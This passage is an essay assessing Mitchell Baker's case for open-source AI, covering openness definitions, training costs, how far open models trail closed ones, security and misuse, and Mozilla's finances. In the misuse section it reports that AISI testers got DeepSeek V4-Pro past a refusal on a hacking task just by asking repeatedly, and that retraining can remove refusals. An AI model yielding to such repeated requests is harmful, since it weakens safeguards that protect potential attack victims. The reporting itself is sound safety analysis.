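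Mozilla has since moved towards describing degrees of openness. In February 2024, it and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people at the Columbia Convening to discuss what "open" should mean for AI. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists Baker among the participants, along with Maffulli and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The resulting framework appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (20 August 2026), Surman explained that the framework rates openness separately for data, code, weights, documentation and other parts, and by design sets no single correct level. The Linux Foundation had earlier proposed a three-tier grading, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025).

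A graded description of openness is more informative than a yes or no. A buyer learns more about R1 from "open weights, undisclosed data" than from "not open source." Graded descriptions also make what Baker calls open washing harder, at least when people use the terms precisely. But the European Union's AI Act exempts open source AI from some of its duties, so a regulator has to decide whether a given model qualifies. That decision requires a cutoff, and if the movement doesn't agree on one, lawmakers or companies will set it.

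Baker's "moment in time" has now lasted two years. FOSS Force (2025) reported that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, still rejected the AI version a year after its release. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a November post by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), described the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, and on 1 December the OSI's website still listed version 1.0. Kühn had predicted that the OSI would find it nearly impossible to tighten the text once people relied on it, because systems that had counted as open source would lose that status. So far very few prominent models have that status, which makes Baker's hope more realistic than Kühn expected.

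## Where the comparison between the web and AI holds and where it fails

Baker used the phrase "same, same, only different" to answer people who say that generative AI changes everything, so past experience no longer counts. She acknowledged that free software developed in obscurity and had years to work out its licences and communities, while AI is developing in what she called a carnival atmosphere, with far more money involved. But she thought her movement had already faced the usual objections to open AI, that it is too hard or too dangerous.

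### Whether AI has to be expensive

Baker replied that open software was never cheap to build either. Linux took a decade of work, and AOL paid heavily for the browser before Mozilla launched it. She also doubted that AI needs so much money. She thought it was "no accident" that OpenAI, a company founded by billionaires, used an architecture that only the very rich could afford, and that DeepSeek had shown generative AI did not need that architecture.

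According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 is built on, in 2.788 million hours of chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $5.576 million, less than a fifth of what Mozilla put into Mozilla.ai. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta needed 30.84 million hours on better chips to train a version of Llama that performed about as well or worse.

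The $5.576 million covers only chip time for the official training run. It excludes salaries, DeepSeek's earlier research and the experiments that led to the design. *Olmo 3* (2025) shows what such figures can miss. At the same $2 an hour, training the largest model in Ai2's Olmo 3 family would cost $2.75 million. But the team also had to try out several settings at once on hundreds of chips, and unstable machines stretched an 18-hour job over several days.

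DeepSeek's design was not very different either. V3 is a transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that ChatGPT also uses. DeepSeek saved money with refinements such as a "mixture of experts", which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for computing needs to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. If Baker used "architecture" loosely, to mean the whole approach of spending more and more, DeepSeek supports her because good engineering greatly reduced the cost, but performance still depended on computing power.

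Leading labs rarely reveal what they spend on training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives no estimate of the computing used to train 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It does have estimates, which it labels speculative, for two closed models from 2025. By those estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, and Grok 4 took about 86 times as much. At DeepSeek's cost per calculation, that is very roughly $120 million for GPT-5 and $900 million for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, so the 2026 models may well have cost more.

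Training a model is expensive, but the bigger problem for the comparison with software is that the expense tends to recur. Mozilla could draw on AOL's investment for years because code keeps much of its value and volunteers could improve it one patch at a time. Volunteers can adapt a released model too, but matching a much better one usually takes another big training run, which somebody has to pay for.

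So far companies have mostly paid for open models, and they can change their minds. By Baker's account, Meta's Llama was the movement's biggest asset for well over a year, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, Meta's model of April 2026, as available only through an interface that Meta controls. Mozilla reported in September that another company, a major US lab, had gone back to releasing weights. This dependence on companies resembles the web during Mozilla's years under AOL, which Baker is unlikely to want to repeat.

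### How far behind open models are

Despite the difference in spending, open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's survey adds a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis and an estimate based on the length of the tasks each model can complete. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

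| Measure | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's index, 1 September 2026 | 5 points | Mozilla |
| Artificial Analysis index, 1 September 2026 | 3 points | Mozilla |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

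Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is larger on private benchmarks, which suggests that public tests somewhat overstate how good open models are. Open models are also not clearly catching up, since Epoch AI had put the lag at three months in October 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects them to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they lack. In Mozilla's survey, open models matched closed ones at building web pages but did much worse at professional knowledge work. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro scored 41%.

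Open models are cheaper, but how much cheaper varies a lot. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and 30% as much as Claude Fable 5, which scored two points higher than the open model. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could reliably solve. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The following month DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which still left V4-Pro much cheaper.

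The lag is longer than four months for an external brain that runs on its owner's machine, because the best open models need a server. Mozilla put the best model for a single graphics chip 23 points below the top of the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models on consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year, and a year-old model could probably still recall last week's conversation well.

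By Baker's modest standard for winning, open AI is doing well among developers. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of them. However, Mozilla's survey found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tooling, not a lack of capability or money. Developers complained most often about the cost of infrastructure, but those who had given up on open models raised it about as often as those who still used them, which supports Mozilla's reading.

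### What inspection does for security

Baker told FOSDEM that in Firefox's early years she answered "a million questions" from people who assumed that open code must be less secure. She would tell them that closed products had similar flaws that their users didn't know about.

Recent evidence supports her. Anthropic tested whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could use recent security fixes to work out how to attack computers that had not yet installed them. The model built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. The samples are small and the two tasks were not identical, but secrecy evidently gave Windows little protection.

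The evidence gives less support to the idea that people will inspect code because it is public. In an earlier collaboration with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. In April 2026, with access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months. One flaw was 20 years old, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, even though anyone could have read the code during that time.

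AI has made inspecting code much easier, but openness is only partly responsible. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a method in which the model is allowed to rewrite the isolated part of Firefox that displays websites and then look for a way to break out of it. Microsoft could use the same method on its own unpublished source code.

Open development also creates a risk here, because Mozilla adds some fixes to its public code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

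The analogy is weakest when people need to inspect the model itself. If a reviewer finds a flaw in Firefox, a programmer can change the faulty lines. Even when a model's weights are public, no one can tell from reading them why it gives a dangerous answer or which numbers to change. Baker's reproducibility test would not solve this. The training data would help outsiders check what went into the model, but if they reproduced it, they would understand the copy no better than the original. Weights do help specialists, and AISI says some of its own safety research requires them. That is a good reason to give researchers access, but a developer can do so without publishing the weights.

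### Releases that nobody can recall

Baker divided the security question into software flaws, which she considered familiar, and geopolitics, which she considered new. Misuse fits neither category, and it is where AI differs most from a browser. A flaw in Firefox mainly endangers its users, so they want the update, but people who use a model to attack others have no reason to install a safer version.

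A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options by releasing the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but others can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without undoing the training, by asking again a few times.

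Before her keynote, Baker had addressed misuse by signing Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories conceded that malicious people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. That argument treats product safety and protection from misuse as one issue. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* separates them, describing openness as generally a boon for making AI products safe but acknowledging "vigorous debate" about whether it helps malicious users.

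Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave a better reply on a panel with Baker in February 2024. According to the highlights in *Making the Most of Open Source AI* (Zemlin, Baker and colleagues, 2024), he accepted that Llama 2 could probably tell people some things useful for disinformation or a bioweapon. But he said people could also find that information elsewhere, so the question was how much risk the model added. He suggested that regulation might target a later stage, when someone spreads the disinformation or makes the weapon. The next month, Mozilla (2024) publicised a joint letter urging "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models.

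Liang's test is fair, but Llama 2 passed it partly because it wasn't very capable. AISI found that by mid-2026 the best open models could match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, though well behind the best American models. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test its safeguards and gave selected security partners access first.

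On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It linked the falling cost of these attacks to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Both sides can cite this report. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and some apparently got into closed models through resellers, so keeping weights private would not have stopped them all. But attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, which adds risk even if the techniques are old. A company with a closed model can also cut off a reseller it catches. The NCSC's wording does not show how much of the rise came from open models, and Liang's test can't be applied without that number.

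Defenders benefit from AI too. Earlier that month the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Defenders who get a strong model first can fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent. The evidence therefore supports delaying the release of weights for the models that are best at hacking, probably by more than two weeks. It gives much less support to restricting open models in general.

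Baker doesn't dismiss the dangers of AI. At FOSDEM she called it fascinating, exciting and terrifying, and the BBC World Service titled its November interview with her *AI consequences ‘unimaginable’ says Mozilla boss* (2023). Her views on human extinction are harder to establish. Digital Watch's *In Conversation with Mitchell Baker* (2023), a machine-generated summary of her conversation at a UN trade conference that December, lists the existential threat from AI among her points, along with a warning that stopping development might drive it underground. But the summary also attributes the point about existential threat to her interviewer, so it is weak evidence of what Baker believes.

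### Firefox in a "brutal" market

Baker told FOSDEM that the consumer market is "brutal", and Firefox's decline supports her view. Firefox, an open browser owned by a nonprofit, lost most of its users while competing with Chrome and now has only a few percent of the world's browser use. Microsoft had neglected Internet Explorer, but Google kept improving Chrome and could advertise it on the most visited page on the web. Today's AI companies are much more like Google in this respect than like the Microsoft of 2004.

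Google built Chrome on an open source project, Chromium, and Microsoft now uses the same code for its Edge browser. Open source code therefore came to dominate the browser market, even though Mozilla, the organisation bound to the public interest, lost that market to commercial companies. Something similar may be happening in AI, where commercial companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

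Mozilla also depends on the winner, Google. In May 2025 its finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US antitrust case over Google's search business that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue, and that about 85% of that came from Google. He asked the court not to ban the payments, and in September the judge allowed them to continue. Baker says Google must not own people's external brains, yet the organisation she built to offer an alternative could hardly pay its staff without Google's money. Later that year, in the strategy post *Rewiring Mozilla*, Mozilla set a target of 20% yearly growth in non-search revenue.

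Baker had left Mozilla's boards by then, so the AI products that followed are only indirect evidence of her views. Mozilla announced an "AI Window" for Firefox that users would have to switch on, and promised never to force AI on users of the classic browser. When Mozilla's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, said in December 2025 that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser", many users still objected loudly. Mozilla promised a single switch to turn off the AI features and released it with Firefox 148 in February 2026.

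Angry comments don't measure how many people use a feature, but they suggest that Mozilla is in an awkward position. Many of Firefox's remaining users choose it because they distrust the rest of the industry, and some want a browser without AI, while people who want AI already have ChatGPT. When Baker stepped down as chief executive, she said she wanted to give people an alternative with "better products" (Fortune, 2024). By her account of how industries change, a more ethical AI would have to attract people who don't care about its ethics, and Mozilla has not yet made one that does.

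### Whether "FLOSS must win" keeps the condition of 2018

In 2018 Baker accepted that an open system could still be bad for people. Her slogan for AI doesn't mention this, though she came close to saying it in parts of the keynote. She asked for systems with "some public benefit", and said Mozilla had taken its time over Firefox's translation feature because it was more reluctant than others to ship something that wasn't ready.

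Baker did not apply the same test to other people's models. She left open whether Meta was an ally, although she said it clearly did not share the movement's values in many areas. With DeepSeek, she considered the licence, the founder's views on openness and the geopolitics, but not how its models treat their users.

That question matters more for a model than for a browser, because training shapes a model's answers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commitment to verifiable facts. Because R1 was open, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain it to answer such questions, and released its version within weeks of Baker's keynote.

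But the changes that openness allows are not always good. Retraining can remove a refusal to help with a cyberattack just as it can remove political censorship. Most people will never retrain a model and will get whatever behaviour their assistant's supplier has chosen, so Baker's 2018 condition has to apply to those suppliers, including the ones that build on open models. Her 2023 remark to Patel that open source "isn't enough" fits this situation better than "FLOSS must win".
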